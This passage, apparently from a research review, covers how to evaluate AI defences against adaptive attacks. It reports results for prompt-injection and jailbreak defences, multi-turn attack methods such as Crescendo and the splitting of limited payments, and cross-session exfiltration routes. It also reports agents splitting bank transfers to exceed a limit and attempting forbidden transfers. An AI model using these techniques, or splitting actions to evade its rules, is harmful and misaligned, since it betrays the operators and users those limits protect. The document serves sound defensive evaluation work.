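A weak attack also reduces robustness when developers train against it. The stronger attack cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding from a claimed 80% to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in a defence that randomly masks and reconstructs pictures. Its accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, while adversarial training alone kept more than 40% on the same kind of network.

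Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated tool can evaluate defences comprehensively, because someone can always build a weak defence that happens to stop a given attack. AutoAttack had covered four of the 13 defences they examined. It succeeded only partly on two of those four, while the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely on both.

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) later documented a much larger failure of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. They placed a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and trained only the added network, very briefly. It left images almost unchanged, yet accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 88%. Accuracy was 75% under AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks but only 1% under its Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so the full package would still have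 exposed this model.

The researchers then built three such models and had the system choose one at random for every query. Accuracy was now 74% under Square Attack, which compares scores from one query to the next, and 70% under Square Attack combined with AutoAttack's attacks for randomised models. An attack that skipped the front part when calculating gradients reduced accuracy to 3%. The gap was widest for a version with adversarially trained classifiers, which had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack, on 500 images.

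The old signs did reveal the masking. Accuracy fell slowly as the limit grew, and was still above zero even when the attacker could replace the whole picture. RobustBench does not accept randomised models, so this failure does not directly affect its rankings. But anyone can run AutoAttack on such a model, and the package only shows a warning that Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss.

Adversarial training has survived all these re-tests. It remains the main exception, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), although it scales poorly to large models.

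### Twelve language-model defences

Evaluators of language models mostly did not apply these lessons. They tested defences on fixed collections of old jailbreaks and prompt injections, or ran a general-purpose attack with little compute. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, judged this worse than how classifiers had been tested ten years earlier. They re-tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks.

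All the attacks repeat one cycle. Something proposes a text, the evaluator scores the target's response, and the best attempts guide the next proposals. Four families differ in how the proposals arise:

- *Gradient-based* attacks use slopes to choose replacement words. They are unreliable on text, and the team used one against a single defence.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains an attacking language model by rewarding it for higher scores. For each test case, the model had 32 sessions of five attempts.
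- *Search* has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, while a second model grades the results from 1 to 10. Each search could make up to 800 queries.
- *Human red-teaming* relies on people. More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The team chose the attacks it thought most likely to work on each defence and checked the successes by hand, since automated judges can be fooled. The tests differ too much to rank all 12 defences.

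Three of the defences train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for a fixed set of prompt injections, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against StruQ, another defence against injections, and against Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% against Circuit Breakers after making only three changes to an attack from the original evaluation.

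Jailbreak attempts succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a defence that adds automatically optimised protective text to the prompt. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. The attack evaded this check and made the target model perform the attacker's task instead of the user's, with over 80% accuracy.

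The other seven defences protect agents against prompt injection. Spotlighting uses markers to help the model tell trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are detectors that flag suspicious text. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action again, an injection probably caused it.

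Nasr and colleagues tested these on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. In the table, "fixed" is the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack text, and "search" is the success rate of the adaptive search. The last column gives the share of user tasks that the Gemini agent completed, measured on the full set of tasks.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search | User tasks completed (Gemini) |
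|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini without any defence, but attacks found by search succeeded 75% of the time. Any defence added to that model would therefore have looked perfect on the fixed test. On Gemini, PIGuard was the most effective defence, with an attack success rate of 71%, but the agent completed only 39% of its users' tasks, about half as many as without PIGuard.

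Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting add no robustness. The Gemini results support this conclusion, but Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, a larger drop than the choice of 80 scenarios would easily explain. The researchers expect a larger budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

As a group, people did better than the search on the 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans because it counts the combined attempts of many people against a single run of the search. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search, so an evaluator who hires one tester should not expect 100%.

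The 12 defences also leave out an important type, in which the agent fixes its plan of action before reading any untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues skipped these defences because most of their chosen injections could not succeed against them, whatever the wording. They add that such defences suit a limited range of tasks and make agents noticeably less useful.

### Whether an unlimited attacker is realistic

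Real attackers have limited time and money, and an operator may block an account after a few suspicious messages. It may therefore seem unfair to call a defence broken because an attacker without these limits can beat it.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers usually assume a powerful attacker so that a defence doesn't look strong just because the test was weak. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as with encryption. But breaking encryption takes more computation than any current technology can supply, and a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day offers nothing close to that protection. Athalye and colleagues had similarly argued that a classifier is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds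 instead of one.

The budgets in the experiment were small, and almost anyone could make as many queries as the search typically needed. In the scenarios where it succeeded, the search took a median of 13 queries to find its first success on the undefended Gemini agent, 14 with Spotlighting, and 46 with PIGuard.

The assumption about feedback is easier to question. The search had access to the agent's response to each attempt and, for the detectors, a confidence score. Someone who hides instructions in an invoice may see neither. They could still practise on their own copy of a public product, and attacks can often succeed with only partial knowledge. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when it was given no information about the defence and 95% when it was given full information.

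The objection is stronger when an operator has to choose between imperfect defences. In one competition task on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. If each failed attempt risks exposing the attacker, that reduction could be valuable, even though a persistent attacker eventually gets through. These rates also depend on who takes part. In another task, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard. Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks. A defence must withstand the strongest attacker anyone can assemble before it can be called robust, but operators deciding whether to deploy it also need to know how often attacks succeed at realistic budgets.

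### Re-tests in 2026

Some developers have since changed their practice. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), for example, tests its proposed defense against a language model that reads each reply and revises its next attempt.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence configurations, in which the attacker tried to extract secrets given to the model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With only their default safeguards, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each leaked all their secrets, the first two within ten rounds. The defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user received it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence,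 but only for a narrow task, because a program can search a response for a known secret but has no such string to search for when the failure is harmful advice.

Other developers have also moved protection outside the model, using rules that limit what an agent may do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that these developers still test the rules mostly on attacks written before the defence existed, and that current confidence in the rules is premature.

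## Defining the test when the input is a conversation

Suppose the target is a bank's assistant that can make payments. Its rules allow it to send a new payee at most 1,000 euros a day without an identity check. Someone holding a customer's unlocked phone asks it to send 1,600 euros to a new payee, and it refuses. The person then makes four separate requests to send 400 euros to the same payee.

| Turn | Request | Reply | Sent today | Rule kept so far? |
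|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,600 | Refuses | €0 | Yes |
| 2 | €400 | Pays | €400 | Yes |
| 3 | €400 | Pays | €800 | Yes |
| 4 | €400 | Pays | €1,200 | No |
| 5 | €400 | Pays | €1,600 | No |

The assistant breaks the rule at the third transfer. Checking each request and reply separately misses the violation, because each 400-euro transfer is acceptable on its own. Detecting it requires adding up the payments across the whole conversation.

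*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure in a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. The agent makes three purchases of $90, each within the per-purchase limit, and exceeds the daily limit by spending $270. A more accurate check on single purchases would not help, since the third purchase looks the same as the first. A check can also come too early. In another example from the paper, an insurance application lists $210,000 in past losses and passes a check that they don't exceed $250,000. A later document adds $75,000, which puts the total over the limit, but nobody checks it again.

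Neither example involves an attacker, and an agent may split a payment without any prompting. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) uses a simulated bank that limits each transfer to $1,000 and explicitly bans splitting. One request was for a $2,000 transfer, described as an internal correction. Without access to tools, the model refused because the amount was over the limit. With tools, it announced two separate transactions and sent $1,000 twice. The experiment used two older open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, so it is weak evidence of how often current agents do this.

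### The conversation as a sequential process

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn jailbreaks, write a conversation as a loop. Let $H_{t-1}$ be the record of all messages and replies before turn $t$. With small changes to their notation, each turn has three steps:

$$q_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid g,H_{t-1}),\qquad r_t\sim M(\cdot\mid H_{t-1},q_t),\qquad H_t=\big(H_{t-1},q_t,r_t\big)$$

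The attacker, with goal $g$, reads the record and chooses the next message $q_t$. The target $M$ replies with $r_t$, which for an agent includes any action it takes. The message and reply are then added to the record. The system prompt is part of $M$, not the record, so the attacker does not see it. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from" and is used because a language model can give different replies to the same text. In the bank example, $q_1$ is the request for 1,600 euros and $r_1$ is the refusal. The attacker reads the refusal in $H_1$ and makes $q_2$ a request for 400 euros.

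The symbol $\pi$ stands for the attacker's *strategy*, a rule that gives the next message for every record the attacker might face. It replaces the single altered picture $x'$ in a classifier test. The simplest kind of strategy is a script written in advance. Suppose the target could only refuse or comply. A ten-turn script would have 10 messages, but a strategy that reacts to every reply would need a message for each possible sequence of earlier replies, or $1+2+4+\dots+512=1{,}023$ in total. Real replies vary far more than this, so evaluators cannot list all the strategies and need a person or a program to carry one out.

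*SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, extends the loop. The attacker can revise its overall plan between turns and run several conversations at once, using what it learns in one to choose messages in another. It can also assemble the final output from pieces of different replies. The attack succeeds at the first turn where a judge's score for that output reaches a set threshold, provided that turn is within the budget.

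*Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) shows how much the strategy matters by testing six models against custom behavioural policies. With a single message, the models seriously violated between 0.2% and 3.9% of the behaviours tested. In simple multi-turn conversations, the range was 0.1% to 7.9%, and five of the six models did no worse than with one message. When an attacking program planned the conversation, the range rose to 25.1% to 84.4%. Part of that increase comes from extra attempts, because a behaviour counted as violated if any one of five strategies succeeded.

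### Safety as a property of the whole record

The function $V(H_t)$ equals 1 if the record up to turn $t$ contains a violation, and 0 otherwise. *Dialogue-level safety* means that $V$ is still 0 when the conversation ends. For the bank, $V$ becomes 1 as soon as a day's payments to a new payee pass 1,000 euros without an identity check.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, call this kind of safety "a trace property". A trace lists, in order, the set of facts that hold at each turn. They write forbidden patterns in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. For instance, the formula $\mathbf{F}(p\wedge\mathbf{X}q)$ is true if $p$ holds at some turn and $q$ holds at the next. Here $p$ might be "the user asks for help with a fraud" and $q$ "the assistant gives detailed instructions". All their patterns require something substantive from the assistant, so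 a user's request for something forbidden is not a violation on its own.

Once one of these patterns has occurred, nothing later in the conversation cancels it. The same should hold for $V$. Suppose the bank's assistant sends 1,200 euros in three transfers and then correctly refuses a fourth. Zhang and colleagues allow the judge to read either one reply or the whole history, but a judge that reads only the last reply would mark this conversation as safe.

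The counterpart of robust accuracy is the probability that the target stays safe for $T$ turns against the worst allowed strategy:

$$\rho_T=\inf_{\pi\in\Pi}\Pr\big[V(H_T)=0\big]$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of strategies the threat model allows, and $\inf$ is the lowest probability that any of them can achieve or approach. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) defines multi-turn robustness in this form, for an attacker who sees the state of the conversation before choosing each message.

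An evaluator can try only some of the strategies in $\Pi$. Suppose three attackers pursue the same goal in 100 conversations each, and the target stays safe in 97, 91 and 88 of them. The estimate of $\rho_T$ is the lowest of the three rates, 88%, rather than their average of 92%, and a better attacker might bring it lower. As with classifiers, the true value can't be higher than the target's true safety rate against any one attacker. But 88 out of 100 is a noisy measurement, and the lowest of several noisy measurements tends to be too low. It is safer to run the most successful attacker again on fresh conversations and report that result.

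### The parts of the two tests

| Classifier test | Conversation test | In the bank example |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed change: $D(x,x')\le\epsilon$ | The messages and access the attacker may use | Anything a customer can type into the chat |
| Correct label $y$ | A written rule, and a judge that applies it to the whole record | At most €1,000 a day to a new payee without an identity check |
| Gradient of the loss | Replies, and sometimes a judge's scores, that guide the next message | The refusal of €1,600, which suggests asking for less |
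| Robust accuracy | $\rho_T$, estimated from the most successful attacker tried | The chance that the limit holds all day |
| Query limit | Budget of turns, retries, restarts and queries | 20 messages in up to three chats |

The first row has the weakest match, because there is no agreed measure of distance between messages. "Send 400 euros" and "Send 900 euros" differ by one character but mean different things, while "Please transfer four hundred" shares few characters with the first and means the same. On images, the limit $\epsilon$ restricted the attacker and also kept the picture similar enough that the correct label stayed the same. A limit on the number of changed characters restricts the attacker but doesn't ensure that the message keeps its meaning.

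Liu and colleagues still need a measure of distance for their proofs (covered in a later section), so they let the attacker change up to five characters of a reference message. They acknowledge that the resulting guarantee does not cover attacks that work through meaning, such as Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and escalates step by step.

A conversation also has no fixed correct answer. When the customer asks for the third 400 euros, the assistant could correctly refuse, ask for identification or offer the 200 euros left under the limit. The correct response to the same request can also change during the conversation, since paying 400 euros is within the limit at turn 3 but exceeds it at turn 4.

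For many requests, even the full record doesn't settle what the right reply is. In *Robust Critics*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) model the conversation as a series of decisions by the target, which cannot see the user's intentions. A harmful-sounding question may come from a curious, well-meaning person, and an innocent-sounding one may open an attack. The target has to infer which is more likely from the history, because it would fail ordinary users if it always assumed bad intent and be easy to exploit if it never did. The bank's payment limit avoids this problem because it applies to every customer, whatever their intentions.

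Finally, a language model's replies vary between runs. It may refuse a message on one run and comply on the next, whereas an ordinary classifier gives the same altered picture the same label each time, so one run shows whether that picture fools it. If an attack succeeds in 5% of independent runs, an attacker who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success ($1-0.95^{20}$). A single success proves that the target can fail, but the evaluator has to repeat the attack to find out how often. Yu and colleagues removed this variation by having the model always pick the most probable next word. That makes a test repeatable, but the result may not hold for a product that picks words at random.

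### Rando and colleagues' case that the field is not progressing

Rando and colleagues argue that these differences make progress hard to achieve and to detect. They first circulated the paper in February 2025 as "Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate". The version at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, has the blunter title "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", though in the text they warn only that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress".

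Some researchers argue that adversarial robustness problems have become harder to define, because the field no longer agrees on what counts as success or even as an attack. If any input that leads to harmful text is an attack, then so is asking the model to repeat a harmful passage, which gives the user nothing new. Some threat models even allow the attacker to retrain the target model. Testing an image classifier this way would be pointless, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can make it inaccurate.

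Adversarial problems are also harder to solve in conversations. Harmfulness can't be written as a loss function, so automated attacks pursue substitutes, such as making the model begin its reply by agreeing to help. Even for this modest goal, automated methods search text inefficiently and often do little better than random search. People still find stronger attacks than programs do. Without strong automated attacks, developers can't train against the worst case as they do with image classifiers, so they mostly train against known attacks.

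In the third step, evaluation, researchers often use a language model as the judge. A defence built around a similar model can then score almost perfectly by blocking what the judge would have flagged. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so two teams testing the same product a month apart may be testing different systems.

Rando and colleagues discuss several replies, one of which is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security. Researchers could still define toy problems for language models, for example by limiting an attacker to a prefix of fixed length, but have mostly chosen not to. This reply explains the difficulty but doesn't make the results easier to measure.

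Another argument is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images. A classifier must label a picture "guacamole" when it shows guacamole but not when it shows a cat, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can break a harmful request into harmless questions and combine the answers afterwards. No single reply then contains the forbidden output, which is the same problem as in the bank example.

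Companies might also settle for layers of protection that make failures rare. Rando and colleagues accept that this has helped users, but object that complicated and secret systems are harder for outsiders to test. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues reply that newer models may have improved against typical attacks but not against the worst ones. For example, in re-tests by Nasr and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini withstood the standard injection but not their adaptive search.

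The argument is stronger for harmful text than for rules about actions. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear, such as sending an unauthorised email, and that evaluators can measure it directly. In the bank example, they can add up the payments. Even there, the unlimited choice of messages and the effort of building a realistic test environment remain problems.

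For scientific work, they recommend narrow problems with exact definitions, like small changes to images. Liu and colleagues' five-character limit defines such a problem, but it also shows a drawback of the advice, because it excludes the gradual persuasion that makes conversations different. An evaluator testing a product usually has to accept a wide range of attacks instead, and define everything else precisely.

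### Choices in the threat model

The attacker may be the user, a thief with the user's phone or a stranger who hides instructions in an invoice. These attackers differ in what they can send and which responses they can see. In their survey, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker sees only the target's replies unless a method needs access to the model's internals. In a test, the attacker's messages can come from a person, a fixed template or another language model.

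**Rewinding and restarting.** Zhang and colleagues' framework lets an attacker retry a message, go back to an earlier turn or start again. Someone with direct access to a model can delete a refusal from the record and continue. A customer using a bank's LLM agent usually can't, and nobody can rewind a completed payment. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and a refusal ends the conversation. The attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. If the attacker can erase refusals and try each step up to three times, it succeeds 67% of the time, assuming the tries are independent.

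**Memory across sessions.** If the thief makes two transfers of 400 euros in one chat and two in another on the same day, each chat contains only 800 euros of payments, but the day's total of 1,600 euros breaks the rule. The record therefore has to cover the same period as the rule, here a day. It also has to group events correctly. Kurady and colleagues warn that totals go wrong when one person or company appears under several identities, as when a payee has two accounts.

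Clearing the chat may leave other stored data in place. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, lists places where an attack can build up between sessions, including an agent's memory, a shared file and a database row. For example, an agent might read a secret setting in one session, summarise it as ordinary prose in a second and send the summary out in a third. Information can also build up outside the system, when an attacker asks hundreds of harmless questions and combines the answers. An evaluator who resets the whole environment after each chat will miss the attacks that depend on stored files or memory.

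**The system prompt and monitors.** Testing the bare model measures something different from testing the product, which includes the system prompt, any monitor and the payment software. If the payment software enforces the daily limit, the model may try to exceed it in every test, but the product never will exceed it. Li and colleagues' survey also distinguishes the monitor from the judge. The judge scores the test afterwards using whatever information the evaluator gives it, while the monitor runs during the conversation and may have access to one turn, one session or several linked sessions. A monitor that checks one turn at a time would approve all four transfers of 400 euros.

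The test must define what counts as a violation. Azarafrooz does this by tying each test case to one of seven written roles. The financial adviser, for example, may discuss legal investments but must not reveal account data or make trades. An evaluator also has to decide whether blocked attempts count, since leaving them out can halve the reported violation rate. In one group of tasks in Yu and colleagues' simulated bank, Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of cases when the software blocked them and completed them in 41% when the software let them through.

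For the bank, a complete threat model might read as follows:

The attacker holds a customer's unlocked phone and sees the assistant's replies, but not its system prompt. They may send 20 messages in one day, in up to three chats, and cannot delete earlier turns. The target is the assistant with its system prompt, monitor and payment software, all in the versions running on the test date. Payments and stored memory carry over between chats. The attack succeeds if more than 1,000 euros reaches a new payee that day without an identity check, regardless of what the assistant writes. The evaluator reports blocked attempts separately.

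## Choosing the attacker and its budget

The bank's threat model allows 20 messages in up to three chats but does not specify who writes them. An evaluator can replay a fixed script, have a language model write each message in response to the last reply, or hire people. The choice affects the test's cost, the range of failures it can find (coverage), and whether a second test would give the same result (repeatability).

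| Attacker | Cost | Coverage | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | A few queries per goal | Only attacks that someone has already written | High: every target gets the same messages |
| Language model | Cents per conversation | Many conversations, but within the habits of one model and method | Moderate: the settings stay the same, but the messages vary |
| Human testers | Up to half an hour of skilled work per attempt | New ideas, within the testers' expertise | Low: results change with the testers and their experience |

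### Fixed scripts

Scripts can be surprisingly strong. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) tested 11 single-turn jailbreak methods on five models, using 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. One method consists of eight fixed templates, at least one of which worked on 90.7% of requests on average. Another set of eight averaged only 24.1%. Against one of the models, the first set succeeded on 83.5% of requests and the second on none, so an evaluator who used the second set would have greatly overestimated that model's robustness.

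A script's low success rate is weak evidence of safety, because the developers may have trained the model to resist that script. Scripts are more useful for checking whether an update has brought back an old failure.

### Human testers

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, asked crowdworkers to chat naturally with a bot while trying to provoke an offensive reply. The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data contains 5,784 conversations. A full conversation had seven messages from each side. The worker labelled each reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels.

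The results depended on the testers. Many started with profanity, which filters catch easily. When new instructions suggested open questions about sensitive topics instead, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 21% according to the people who checked the labels, and doubled according to the workers. The odds also rose by about 15% with each further message and by about 4% with each further task a worker completed. Xu and colleagues think the workers were learning each bot's weaknesses, although a bot may also become easier to provoke as a conversation gets longer. Workers who came back for more tasks had also done better than average on their first task. Two bots tested a month apart may therefore face testers of different skill.

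To remove this variation, Xu and colleagues set aside 180 conversations as a fixed test and had every bot reply to them. Their basic bot replied acceptably 55% of the time, which rose to 94.4% with a filter trained on the rest of the data. The fixed test is repeatable, but it doesn't let testers adapt to a bot's replies. The filter also learned from conversations collected in the same way as the test, so it might do less well against new testers.

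*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) used experienced professionals as attackers. Up to three people attempted each goal independently, and each had 30 minutes. Both reviewers and GPT-4o checked the successes. The team published 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 messages. The table gives results for 240 HarmBench goals on three defended versions of Llama 3 8B. In the automated column, a goal counts as reached if any of six attacks succeeded.

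| Defence | Six automated attacks | Human testers | Average minutes per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 |

These figures show that a defence can look strong against single-turn attacks and still fail in conversation. They don't show that people are better attackers than programs, because every automated attack had a single turn, while about 92% of the human successes took more than one. The researchers left out Crescendo, the closest automated equivalent, because its code was not yet available. They also warn that a limit in minutes is hard to compare with a limit in search steps.

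Human testing is slow. At 30 minutes per attempt, one tester could need 120 hours to attempt 240 goals against a single defence. Testers' expertise also limits coverage. Li and colleagues' testers had no technical background in biosecurity, and half an hour was too short for them to recover specialist knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. Li and colleagues therefore dropped the time limit for the biosecurity questions, and the testers succeeded on 51.2% of 43 questions after 240 hours of work.

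### Language models as attackers

Automated conversations cost far less. *AMT-X* (2026), which describes an automated multi-turn attacker, reports an average of $0.067 per attack, so 240 goals would cost about $16. Queries to the target models made up more than two thirds of that cost. Half the successful attacks in that run took two turns or fewer, so attacking a more resistant target would cost more.

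It is harder to establish whether programs also succeed more often than people. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 public security challenges. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual users. However, users chose their own approach, and more skilled users may be more likely to automate. The study also classified any session with over 1,000 requests as automated, so the comparison partly measures the number of attempts. When manual users succeeded, they were often about five times as fast.

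*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's trained attacker found more successful prompt injections than human testers had on a set of scenarios outside its training. The paper adds that people may still find kinds of attack that the trained attacker would not consider.

The attacking model's strength also affects how often attacks succeed. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They first removed the attackers' safety training, because an attacker that refuses to take part can't be used to test the target. Average attack success rose almost linearly with the attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For most targets, attack success dropped sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's.

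An evaluator who keeps the same attacking model for years may see attack success rates fall only because the attacker is outdated. But replacing it breaks the comparison with earlier results. The solution is to run the old and new attackers side by side for at least one round of tests, and always to report which model wrote the messages.

### The five parts of an automated attacker

Two attackers that use the same language model can still differ in how they plan, retry and stop. MT-JailBench (Zhang et al.) separates these choices by dividing a multi-turn attacker into five parts, so that an evaluator can replace one and leave the others unchanged.

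| Part | What it receives | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation function | The goal, and the latest reply or the whole record | Whether the attack has succeeded, or how close it came |
| Strategy | The goal | The general course of the conversation |
| Message generation | The goal, the strategy, the record and earlier scores | The next message |
| Refinement | A message that failed, and its score | How to revise that message |
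| Flow control | The record and the latest score | Whether to continue, retry, go back, restart or stop |

In the bank test, the goal is to send a new payee more than 1,000 euros in a day. The strategy might be to ask for several small payments. Message generation writes the first request, for 400 euros, and the evaluation function adds up the day's payments. If the assistant refuses, flow control may trigger a retry, and refinement rewords the request. After several refusals, flow control may open a new chat.

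An attacker can use the same strategy for every goal or have a language model create new ones for each. It can write all its messages in advance or write each one after reading the target's previous reply.

### Five methods under equal conditions

Zhang and colleagues used this framework to compare five published methods. Crescendo escalates gradually, while Chain of Attack (CoA) plans a series of messages and measures how close the replies come to the goal. Foot-in-the-Door (FITD) builds on small acts of compliance, ActorBreaker approaches the goal through related people or things, and XTeaming creates several personas and plans.

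Each method was tested on 159 HarmBench goals against four targets, in conversations of at most five turns. Qwen-2.5-32B wrote the attacks and GPT-4o judged them. In the first condition, each method kept roughly its published settings and had at most 50 interactions. An interaction is one message to the target and its reply, so each retry counts as one. ActorBreaker could start again with up to five different plans, and XTeaming with up to ten. In the second condition, every method had at most 10 interactions and three retries per turn, and could not restart.

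The researchers also varied the judging. Normally, each method uses its own judge to decide whether an attack succeeded. Under a stricter rule, an attack counted as a success only if three judges agreed: CoA's, FITD's and the five-point-scale judge used for the other three methods. The table gives the success rates on GPT-4o.

| Method | Own budget, own judge | Common limit, own judge | Own budget, three judges | Common limit, three judges |
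|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| CoA | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |

The common limit cut ActorBreaker's success rate from 64.8% to 30.8%, because the method relies on switching to a new plan when one fails. Crescendo's rate rose from 74.2% to 79.3%, a difference of eight goals out of 159, which chance could easily produce.

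Changing the judge affected FITD most, lowering its success rate from 86.8% to 17.6%. When Zhang and colleagues applied each judge separately, CoA's judge counted fewer than half as many FITD successes as FITD's own judge. They suspect that a judge designed alongside an attack may overcount its successes. The stricter figure may also be inaccurate. Requiring all three judges to agree discards any real success that one of them misses, and the judges may share errors because they are all GPT-4o with different instructions.

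With both controls in place, Crescendo rose from fourth to first on GPT-4o, and FITD fell from third to last. The next table compares each method's success rate on the other three targets under its own budget and judge with its rate under the common limit and three judges.

| Method | GPT-5 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% → 18.3% | 72.3% → 63.5% | 61.0% → 45.9% |
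| CoA | 81.1% → 11.3% | 97.5% → 40.3% | 83.7% → 34.6% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% → 10.7% | 59.8% → 17.6% | 52.2% → 18.9% |
| FITD | 71.1% → 7.6% | 92.5% → 28.9% | 93.1% → 22.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% → 25.2% | 89.9% → 59.1% | 76.6% → 39.0% |

CoA's results on GPT-5 depend heavily on the conditions. The controlled figure is 11.3%, but a reader who saw only the 81.1% figure would conclude that the model has little protection.

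GPT-4o and the Llama 3 models date from 2024, and GPT-5 from 2025, so these percentages are weak evidence of how safe current models are. The attacking model is also from 2024, and the results from Panfilov and colleagues suggest that a stronger attacker might have succeeded more often against GPT-5. The finding that budgets and judges can change how the methods rank is likely to hold for longer than the rates.

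### Which parts make the difference

To find out why some methods did better, Zhang and colleagues replaced one part of Crescendo at a time with the equivalent from another method. They tested each version against GPT-4o with a limit of 20 interactions. Message generation accounted for most of the remaining variation, and replacing Crescendo's version always lowered the success rate substantially. Changes to refinement and flow control had moderate effects. Crescendo and XTeaming, the two most successful methods under equal conditions, both generate each message in response to the target's last reply, which may explain their advantage.

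This evidence is limited to one target. The researchers also simplified some parts to make them interchangeable, and they did not test every combination.

A further experiment tested whether an attacker needs a long list of strategies. XTeaming used a different strategy in each run, while Crescendo repeated its single strategy and relied on random variation in the wording. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and the two had similar success rates after 15. XTeaming's opening messages were slightly more varied, but averaged over whole conversations the two were almost equally varied, so a long list of named strategies is poor evidence of wide coverage.

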